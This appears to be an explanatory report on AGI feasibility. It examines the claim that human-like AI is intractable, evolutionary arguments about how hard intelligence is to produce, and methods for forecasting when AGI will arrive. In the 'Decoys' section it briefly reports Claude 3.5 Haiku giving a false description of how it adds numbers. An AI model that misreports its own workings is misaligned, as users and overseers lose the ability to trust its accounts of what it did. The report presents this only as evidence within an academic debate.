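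Guerzhoy has a simpler example that addresses the possible objection that the network succeeded by luck at an intractable task. Suppose the task is to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A short program can compute the average, and the rule is easy to learn from examples, but the same proof would show that it can't be learned.

I think this objection decisively shows that the theorem is not about human cognition, although the mathematics is unaffected.

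### Worst cases and ordinary cases

An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances. Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is hard in the worst case, meaning that every fast method fails on some instances. Guerzhoy compares the claim about human behaviour to a claim about one instance of satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

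Suppose a host is planning a dinner:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Ann comes, Carl must come.
- Ann and Carl cannot both come.

If Ann comes, Carl has to come too, which the last condition forbids. So Ann stays away, and then Bob must come. Each condition involves only two people, so deciding whether one guest comes often decides it for another. Problems like this are called 2-SAT, and a computer can solve them quickly however long the guest list is. If a condition were "Ann, Bob or Carl must come", ruling out Ann would leave two possibilities to explore, and with many such conditions the number of combinations can grow exponentially. SAT in general is NP-hard, but that alone does not determine whether a particular dinner is hard to plan.

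Large instances of NP-hard problems are often manageable. Finding the shortest route through a set of places is NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 locations on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. According to Computational Complexity, AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, while the codes that protect secrets remain unbroken. The codes hold because cryptographers design them to look like noise to anyone without the key.

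Human behaviour could be like chip layout, which is hard in the worst case but manageable in practice, or like a cipher, which is designed to be hard to break. People usually want others to understand them, and a language whose speakers were unpredictable would be useless to them. This suggests that the worst case is a poor guide to how hard human behaviour is to learn, though it doesn't prove that behaviour is learnable.

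### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. They would first need to define human-like behaviour mathematically, because proving a theorem about a distribution requires a definition of that distribution. The definition would have to be specific enough for the proof to use some fact about people that is not also true of photographs.

Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out very complicated algorithms, so their behaviour may include patterns as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. But people have little working memory, so they use pen and paper for anything complicated. If Dr. Ingenia's examples include the written steps, learning becomes much easier. For example, someone who sees each column and carry in the sum of 34957 and 70764 can learn the method one digit at a time, instead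 of having to guess it from the total.

If the examples leave out the steps, the result may be true but uninteresting. For example, a spy can encrypt a message with a *one-time pad*, a secret list of random numbers that determine how far to shift each letter. Without the list, no person or machine can learn to predict the encrypted message, so it would be strange to conclude that a machine lacks human intelligence because it can't. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly use algorithms that already exist as computer code or are close to ones that do. A learner whose examples included the code would have a much easier job.

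A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner. No learner does well on every pattern, but one whose assumptions suit human behaviour might learn it quickly, as image-recognition networks learn photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, reports a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions. Perhaps no one will ever find the right ones for AGI, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

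Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task is a minimum for that of real engineers, because their data are messy and their methods limited. Her data are certainly better, but the theorem also requires her to learn from any distribution, which no real engineer has to do. The difficulty of her task therefore doesn't set a minimum for theirs.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible, or that the theorem can't be repaired. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. They add that anyone who calls it inevitable needs a fast procedure that provably finds it. That seems a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but a forecaster who thinks AGI is likely needs only good evidence.

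### The low bar

The low standard for Dr. Ingenia's program makes the claim about engineers much stronger, because if the task is intractable even at that standard, no feasible method can predict human behaviour noticeably better than chance.

In the example with 16 possible replies, of which 4 are suitable, a program could respond properly to greetings, which make up a tenth of all situations, and reply at random to everything else. It would give a suitable reply in 10 + (0.9 × 25) = 32.5 per cent of situations, far above the required 25.01 per cent. For the theorem to be true of people, almost everything they do would have to look like noise to every feasible learner. Yet children learn to predict other people well enough to live with them. They may rely on structure that evolution built into their brains, but in that case the right built-in structure makes the task feasible.

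Van Rooij and colleagues accept the strong claim and say that present AI systems fail to meet even the low standard. Yet the network that DeepMind trained on human Go games matched the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time, whereas a random choice among 250 legal moves would match it 0.4 per cent of the time.

They could answer that Go has a fixed board, whereas human capacities such as language and reasoning apply to an unlimited range of situations. On their view, a learner may do well when situations are short and simple, then fail as they get longer. That prediction is testable for language, if the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models predicted later words in a passage better than early ones. Longer situations made the task easier, because the earlier text contained clues. (Next words are only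 one kind of human behaviour, and small errors can still add up over a long conversation.)

NP-hardness also concerns how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, and doesn't establish the size at which the problem becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues say that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely "within the next few decades or so", but their theorem doesn't imply any such date. To derive one, they would need to know how complex human situations are and how many steps the best method takes for situations that complex.

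Even a repaired proof might not rule out AGI. Dr. Ingenia's program has to be human-like, meaning that it behaves as people might, but most definitions of AGI require only that a system be human-level. AlphaGo Zero was far better at Go than the network trained on experts' games, though it was worse at predicting experts' moves. A system that learned to do people's jobs by being rewarded for good results would not be attempting AI-by-Learning, although van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" as if one theorem covered both.

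### The claim since 2024

Guerzhoy (2026) reports in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that his rebuttal has now appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published van Rooij and colleagues' paper. The rebuttal's title now has "intractable" in place of "impossible". He now describes the proof as showing that, given the standard assumptions, systems like language models cannot learn some functions that a fast process can generate. That is a real result, but it differs from the headline claim. He also calls the paper a notable example of why formal arguments are useful, since its precision allowed him to find the flaw. But he questions whether such arguments can simply assume that P and NP differ. He argues that physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk, so if producing them is intractable when P and NP differ, either P equals NP or something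 exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP.

Van Rooij and Guest have continued to rely on the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026, they say that van Rooij and colleagues have shown that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They don't discuss the objection that the proof concerns arbitrary distributions, and they have apparently not published a direct reply to Guerzhoy.

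They use the theorem to warn psychologists against replacing human participants with language models, but the warning is justified without it. Centaur sometimes predicted people's choices even after researchers removed the instructions, which is reason enough not to treat it as a stand-in for a person.

### Decoys

Anyone who claims that human cognition is very hard to learn has to explain why language models seem so good at imitating it. Van Rooij and colleagues call the models *decoys*, which look like minds but are nothing close to them. They say people are fooled partly because researchers test the models too gently and companies present "better than the previous model" as if it meant "accurate". In their account, the resemblance disappears under more severe tests, but then a new model comes out and the cycle starts again.

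Some evidence fits this account, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false description of how it adds numbers and the trick that let an amateur beat the Go program KataGo. The advice to test resemblance to human cognition severely is good even if the theorem is false.

But another explanation for these failures is that the models work differently from people and have different weaknesses, which would allow a model to improve until it can do everything people do. Van Rooij and colleagues rule this out in advance, because they infer from the theorem that models will always be "off by light-years". They also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every success is taken to show that the test wasn't critical enough, no result could count against their claim, and without the theorem there is no reason to interpret every success that way.

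They also say that the models must be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a model can be wrong in that many and still be far more reliable than any person. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible situations of 100 bits, so a model that made a mistake in one out of every million would be wrong in about 1.3 × 10^24 of them.

The word "decoy" is fair when someone offers a language model as an explanation of the human mind. It is less useful for judging what the model can do, because a model can write working software whether or not it resembles a human mind.

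### Building a mind and explaining one

Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to keep the idea that thinking is computation but give up what they call *makeism*. Makeists hold that people can build human cognition in a computer, and that building it would be enough to explain it. Some makeists also think this is the only way to explain it. Van Rooij and colleagues find this attitude in early AI, as when Simon said in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn and create".

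They think the theorem refutes the first part of makeism, and it doesn't. But they are right that "thinking is computation" doesn't imply "we can build a thinking machine". Chess shows the difference. Because the game is finite, a program that plays it perfectly must exist, and nobody knows a feasible way to produce one. (Chess also shows why this matters less to engineers than to philosophers, since they built programs that beat every human player without it.)

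Van Rooij and Guest are also right that a working system is not in itself an explanation. Their example is a tide table, which lists the times of high water but not the moon's role in causing it. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a machine that behaved exactly like a person might still work differently, though psychologists could at least take it apart to study it.

Their alternative is to use complexity theory to test ideas about the mind. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people plan their errands by finding the shortest route through all the shops. That problem is NP-hard, yet people with 20 errands set off within a minute or so. The psychologist should therefore look for something easier that people might be doing, such as finding a fairly short route. She can learn this without building anything. The same reasoning helps engineers, because a machine that has to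 match people at errands doesn't need the shortest route either.

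## What evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to produce

Guerzhoy's observation that physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk is part of an older argument about AI. Evolution has no goals or understanding. Small random changes occur, and those that help a creature leave descendants spread. If this process could produce a human mind, engineers who know what they are aiming at should be able to make something as capable. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way from the 1970s. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it.

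Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The argument leaves open whether engineers would copy the brain, imitate evolution or do something quite different. It challenges the difficulty premise directly.

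Step 2 claims that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, and that engineers can do without extreme difficulty whatever evolution did without extraordinary luck. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman defends the second claim by treating evolution's achievements as an upper limit on how hard a problem is. Engineers can plan ahead and use theory, so they have achieved things that were hard for evolution or that it never did, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. The limit is only rough, since no machine can yet copy itself as bacteria do. Evolution also had several billion years and enormous populations.

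### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

The first claim looks safe, because evolution did produce people. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that people would observe this however unlikely it had been. They compare two possibilities:

- **Non-hard Intelligence.** Evolution can improve simple nervous systems step by step until they reach human intelligence, and it does so on most planets with life.
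- **Hard Intelligence.** Evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, everyone who asks how hard it is to produce lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only places with observers get observed. Someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that everyone she meets has won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

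People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't terribly hard to evolve. Suppose sonar exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets that have people like us, and both possibilities seemed equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. We can't make the same calculation for human intelligence, because every planet with people like us has it.

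### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

How much people can infer from the fact that they exist is a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** You should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is the group of observers you count yourself among.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Other things being equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine this with SSA and call the combination SIA for short.

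They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates 10 people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and then discover that its number is 10 or lower.

| | Probability of tails before you see the number | Probability of tails afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| SIA | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, your existence is no evidence about the coin, because there are observers either way. A low room number is strong evidence for heads, because everyone has one if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it produces 100 times as many people, and the low room number then cancels that advantage.

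Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the fact that people evolved doesn't help us decide between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, since every member of the class will find that its own species evolved. But SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, because many more planets would have people like us if intelligence were not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false.

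That conclusion hardly depends on anything biologists could discover, which is a good reason to distrust it. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns a positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. People who accept such consequences elsewhere can accept the evolutionary argument too, but most will want evidence from the fossil record.

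Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, offer a newer alternative. They imagine selecting one observer at random from all those the universe has produced, if it has produced any. The probability of getting any observer at all is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of suitable planets and p is the chance that observers arise on each one. Suppose there are a million planets. P is almost exactly 1 if p is one in ten, about 0.63 if p is one in a million, and about one in a million if p is one in a trillion. Our existence is strong evidence against the last of these, but barely separates the first two.

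The same reasoning would rule out Hard Intelligence in a universe with, say, 10^22 suitable planets. But we still couldn't tell whether the chance of intelligence evolving on each planet was one in ten or one in 10^20, and at the lower figure it would be extremely unlikely on any given planet. If the universe is infinite, our existence can't rule out even a chance of one in 10^1000.

### Hard steps

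The date when people appeared is better evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about 5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and that the Sun would shine steadily for about 10 billion years. Biology determines the first number and nuclear physics the second, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts. Most stars would then die before intelligence evolved on their planets, and where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late in the star's life.

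He proposed that evolution had to get through one or more *hard steps*, each so improbable that it would not be expected to happen while the planet remained habitable. A hard step has about the same tiny chance of happening in any million years, so if it did happen while the planet was habitable, it was about equally likely to happen at any time in that period.

Suppose n such steps had to happen in order within a window of length T. Their dates will be spread like n points placed at random in that window. The points divide the window into n + 1 intervals, and since the intervals are all equivalent, each has the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last interval is the time remaining after the final step.

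With four steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the steps are expected at 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion years after the last one. This fits the Earth quite well, because the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. Watson's (2008) best guess was also four steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, preferred five, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here.

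These estimates are loose. In the four-step example the leftover time has a standard deviation of about 0.9 billion years, nearly as large as its average. The model is better at ruling out large numbers of steps. The chance that all n steps finish with at least 1.1 billion of the 5.5 billion years to spare is (4.4/5.5)^n:

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing so early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
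| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

So the model allows a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. A long series of lucky accidents would have been the worst result for engineers trying to build AI.

We can learn almost nothing from the model about how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear about her only if she succeeds. In a successful hour, she might spend 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours on the three hardest locks, so we couldn't tell from the times which was which. Even a lock that normally took a million years to open would take a similar time in a successful hour.

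For this reason, the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes a Bayesian analysis by Spiegel and Turner, which found that the Earth's record is compatible with the origin of life being either nearly certain or astronomically improbable. AI engineers can ignore this uncertainty because they already have computers and don't need to create living cells.

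Only the recent hard steps could matter for building AGI. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last was human intelligence itself. The other three would then have occurred at random times in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them came in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 3 × 6/4,400, or 0.4 per cent. For the 85 million years or so since the first primates, it is about 6 per cent. Evolution from early primates to people therefore probably took at most one hard step, but that step could have been extremely hard.

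### Whether there were hard steps at all

Most of the people who developed Carter's model were astronomers, economists and futurists. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examined the model from the perspective of geology and biology and proposed an alternative without any hard steps. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025.

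They first consider why some steps seem to have happened only once. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and humans. Barrow and Tipler had argued in 1986 that a hard step should be unique, because an easy one would have happened repeatedly, as eyes did. Mills and colleagues give other possible explanations:

- **Lost evidence.** The step may have happened several times, and all but one of the lineages died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestor had done something similar only about 100 million years ago. It has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would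 know.
- **The first arrival blocks the others.** Once one lineage has filled a niche, beginners can't compete. A new form of life that appeared in a pond today would soon be eaten.
- **The first arrival changes the world.** Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had started.

Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why people would have arrived so late if intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues' second point is that people could not have breathed earlier. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest places where they live permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been fit for people for about 9 per cent of its history. If oxygen rose slowly for geological reasons, intelligence could have been likely to evolve even though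 it appeared late.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?* He accepted that each transition might have waited for the right conditions, but he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the waits were all about as long as each other and as the time the Earth has left. He added that the absence of visible alien civilizations suggests that something on the way from dead matter to a spacefaring species is very improbable.

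His argument from equal spacing is weaker than it looks. The model predicts gaps that are equal on average, but individual gaps should vary a lot, as they do between random points. Mills and colleagues find that the longest gap between the five candidates is only two or three times the shortest. Four random gaps would be that even only about one time in ten, by a short calculation. The candidates may look evenly spaced partly because the people who chose them looked for major events in each part of Earth's history.

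Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they think telescopes could test it. If their alternative is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common around old Earth-like planets. It would also mean that evolution was fairly likely to produce something like human intelligence once conditions allowed it, so the first claim in the evolutionary argument would be true. If Carter was right, most of the luck probably came before there were any brains, and engineers can bypass it. The implications are uncertain if there was a single hard step near the end, which the dates can't rule out.

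### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in other animals. *Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability was not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Betty, a captive crow, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without having been trained to. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools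 and can recognize themselves in mirrors.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals, since it did so several times. That stretch covers most of the history of brains, and so perhaps most of what matters for AI. But there are three reservations about this conclusion.

All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, a worm. If neurons were a hard step, or if that worm happened to have a type of brain that could grow cleverer, every lineage would have benefited from the same luck. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always used light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom think it somewhat more plausible that a hidden design difficulty lies in early neurons than in, say, the Earth's geology. Models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour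 impressively well, but might still have subtle flaws that matter. Researchers have found networks of neurons, such as worm and fly brains, much harder to model.

Octopus intelligence may also be a kind that cannot develop into general intelligence. A chess program plays chess better than any person, but nobody can make it generally intelligent by making it bigger. If the octopus's brain is limited in a similar way, its evolution shows little about how hard it is to produce human intelligence.

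Most importantly, no other lineage has reached human-level thought. This would be strong evidence of a hard last step if the others had had plenty of time, but humans may have cut that time short. Humans drove many species to extinction and took the niche of dominant tool-user, so the first species to build a civilization will usually be the only one. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe, though whether humans caused this is disputed. They were also our close relatives, so they aren't an independent example of intelligence evolving.

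Mills and colleagues doubt that any such gap exists. They cite comparative studies that found no higher mental ability strictly unique to humans, since tool use, problem-solving and social learning all occur in other species. They think people have the same abilities to a greater degree. That is plausible for most abilities, but nothing in other animals comes close to human language, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language and the genetic code as the two great bottlenecks.

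If language was a hard last step in evolution, that would explain why only one species has a civilization. That step wouldn't necessarily be hard for engineers, though, because they can start with its results by pretraining a model on trillions of words that people have already written.

### Replaying evolution on a computer

Engineers could try to evolve an intelligence instead of designing one. They would simulate a population of creatures, test them, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would need if the engineers copied evolution faithfully but simulated only the nervous systems.

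1. There are about 10^19 insects alive. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24. Ten times as many allows for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer must run 10^9 times faster than life.
3. A computer needs between about 1 and 10^10 calculations to simulate one neuron for one second, depending on the level of detail.

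Multiplying these gives between 10^34 and 10^44 calculations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44, but based on their own numbers for neurons, the lower end should be a thousand times higher.

The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 operations per second. A million modern AI chips, at about 10^15 each, would reach 10^21, which is still ten trillion times too slow for the least demanding version of the simulation. These estimates also assume that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers might have to simulate evolution on a million Earths.

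But engineers would not need to copy evolution so faithfully. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of its selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and it often selected against larger brains because they use a lot of energy and mature slowly. It also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Engineers could reward intelligence directly, and they could test a creature with a short puzzle instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders would mean the least demanding version needed only 10^9 calculations a second, less than a phone can do, but a reduction of 5 would leave even that version far out of reach.

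A sceptic could argue that intelligence evolves only in a world as rich as the real one, not in a short puzzle. Simulating every atom of such a world would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that a copy of the prehistoric savannah would be the best training ground for abstract reasoning, and AlphaGo Zero's success after training only on a Go board is a small piece of evidence for their view.

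Modern AI developers avoid most of this computation by not using random mutation. If they changed a network's billion weights one at a time to see whether it improved, they would need a billion tests to learn how every weight should move. Instead, they use *backpropagation*, which calculates all billion directions at once with about as much computation as running the network a few times. It is a larger version of the rule that the adding machine used to correct both of its weights after each error.

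The estimate is therefore best treated as a very generous upper limit, and forecasters of AGI sometimes use it that way. It applies to only one method, and we can't tell from it how much less the easiest method would require.

### What the size of the genome limits

A different calculation measures how long evolution's instructions are, instead of how long it took to find them. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of letters. There are four possible letters, so each pair takes 2 bits:

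3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. The part that matters for building a brain is probably much smaller, because geneticists estimate that natural selection preserves only around a tenth of the genome, and that tenth also has to encode the rest of the body.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have built into a newborn brain through its genes. An adult brain has something like 10^14 synapses, and the genome contains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one, so it can't list the connections individually. It must contain rules for growing a brain and for changing the connections with experience. This counts against the idea that general intelligence needs an enormous stock of special-purpose knowledge built in from the start, as the Cyc project assumed.

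It's easy to infer too much from 750 megabytes, though. The figure leaves out several things:

- **The search.** Short instructions can be very hard to find. There are 2^(6 billion) possible sequences of that length, and evolution had to find one that worked.
- **The reader.** A file of DNA does nothing on its own. It works inside an egg cell that already contains the machinery to read it, and chemistry does much of the building. An engineer without a cell would have to simulate that too.
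- **Experience.** A child learns for years before she can do what an AGI is supposed to do, and what she learns isn't in her genes.

The closest counterpart to the genome in an AI model is the code that defines the network and trains it. Training sets the weights, so they correspond more closely to an adult's synapses than to her genes. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, more than a thousand times as much as the genome. But the code is usually far shorter than the genome's 750 megabytes, which means that AI developers usually build in less information than the genome can hold. They might be building in too little, which would help to explain why a language model needs so many more words than a child to learn language.

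The last step, from ape to human, took a fairly small genetic change. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters. A list of those differences, with the position and new letter for each, would take about 40 megabytes, and insertions and deletions would add more. Only about half the changes happened in the human lineage, and most of them probably have no effect. This fits the view that people mostly have more of what apes already had, but the right small change could still have been very improbable.

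### Moravec's paradox

Moravec was optimistic about the evolutionary argument, but in *Mind Children* (1988) he also observed that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, while it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that evolution has made us so good at both that we don't notice how difficult they are. In his view, abstract thought is recent, so people are bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to outperform them.

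The table compares the age of some skills with the progress of machines. The ages are approximate.

| Skill | Age | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Written arithmetic | 5,000 years | Far faster than people since the 1940s |
| Chess | 1,500 years | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Language | Perhaps a few hundred thousand years | Fluent conversation since the early 2020s |
| Grasping objects with hands | 55 to 85 million years | Still unreliable in late 2026 |
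| Recognizing objects by sight | More than 500 million years | About as good as people on a standard photograph test by 2015 |

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which would take professional mathematicians a long time. In the humanoid robot tests that autumn, every model failed to load a washing machine, a job that many six-year-olds could do.

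A skill's age is not a reliable guide to how hard it is for machines. Sight is the oldest skill in the table, yet machines matched people at a version of it well before they could hold a conversation. Another explanation is the amount of data available. The internet contains billions of photographs and trillions of words, but hardly any records of how firmly a hand should grip a wet plate. Text contains nearly everything a model needs to learn to write, whereas a video of someone washing up doesn't record the forces their hands apply.

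If evolution's long head start is the main problem, robots should improve slowly however much their makers spend, but if the problem is a shortage of data and good equipment, they should improve quickly once engineers supply these. The robot arms stood up bottles much more reliably after engineers improved their control software, which is some evidence for the second explanation. However, standing up a bottle is much easier than doing the laundry, and one experiment with ten attempts can't show how much robots will gain from better equipment.

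How much this delays AGI depends on the definition. A system could qualify under *Levels of AGI* without being able to do physical tasks, but much of the valuable work in OpenAI's definition is physical, such as cooking, cleaning, building and looking after people.

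## How difficulty enters forecasts of when AGI will arrive

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the necessity premise is true. She can give it a probability and work out the chance of AGI by some date, say the end of 2040, from three numbers:

P = r × h + (1 − r) × o

- r is the chance that AGI requires replicating the structure or processes of the human mind.
- h is the chance that somebody manages this by the date, if it is required.
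- o is the chance that another route succeeds by the date, if it isn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that she puts h at 1 per cent, because mapping a human brain is still very expensive, and o at 50 per cent.

| Chance that replication is needed | Calculation | Chance of AGI by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 50% | about 45% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% | about 11% |
| 100% | 1 × 1% | 1% |

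If a forecaster thinks AGI probably doesn't require replicating the human mind, the difficulty of replication hardly affects her forecast. Raising h, the chance that AGI arrives by the forecast date if replication is necessary, from 1 to 10 per cent raises her forecast only from 45 to 46 per cent. If she thinks replication is probably necessary, the same change raises it from 11 to 18 per cent. She should also revisit h if she thinks AGI needs only a few human-like processes, such as lasting memory, because engineers might supply those without mapping anybody's brain.

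Evidence can change r, a forecaster's probability that AGI requires replicating the human mind. Suppose she starts with r at 80 per cent, then sees a machine that wasn't copied from a brain do something she considers four times as likely if replication is unnecessary than if it is necessary. Her odds that replication is necessary fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so r falls to 50 per cent and her forecast rises to about 26 per cent.

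Someone with a low r still has to estimate o, and AGI could be very hard to build by any route. Forecasters estimate that difficulty in three main ways.

### Counting the years of failure

One way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to ignore how AI works and ask how long people have been trying to build it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) describes someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers put in each year and that they have not yet built an AGI.

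He began with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events of unknown probability. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80 per cent

That gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule gives researchers a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, after comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies scientists have tried to build. After N years without success, the chance for the next year is then 1/(300 + N), and the forecast for 2036 drops to 4 per cent.

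In Davidson's model, 70 years of failure to build AGI lowers the yearly chance of success from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, too small a drop to show that AGI must be extremely hard, as people sometimes infer. He concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must have believed, before research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

His forecast rose when he counted effort instead of years, because the number of researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, and he thought anything from 1 to 18 per cent was reasonable. The estimate included an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. Giving Landgrebe and Smith a one in ten chance of being right therefore lowers a forecast by only about a tenth.

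Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do. That made sense as a starting point, but someone who has watched the systems of 2026 knows far more than the isolated observer he imagined.

### Comparing computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Davidson also worked, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that the computation behind the brain gives a rough idea of how much computation a company would need to train a machine of similar ability, but she did not assume that an AGI must work like a brain.

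Her estimates, which she called biological anchors, depend on what counts as training a brain. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, summarizes the amounts for 2020 methods as follows.

| Anchor | Calculations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
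| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

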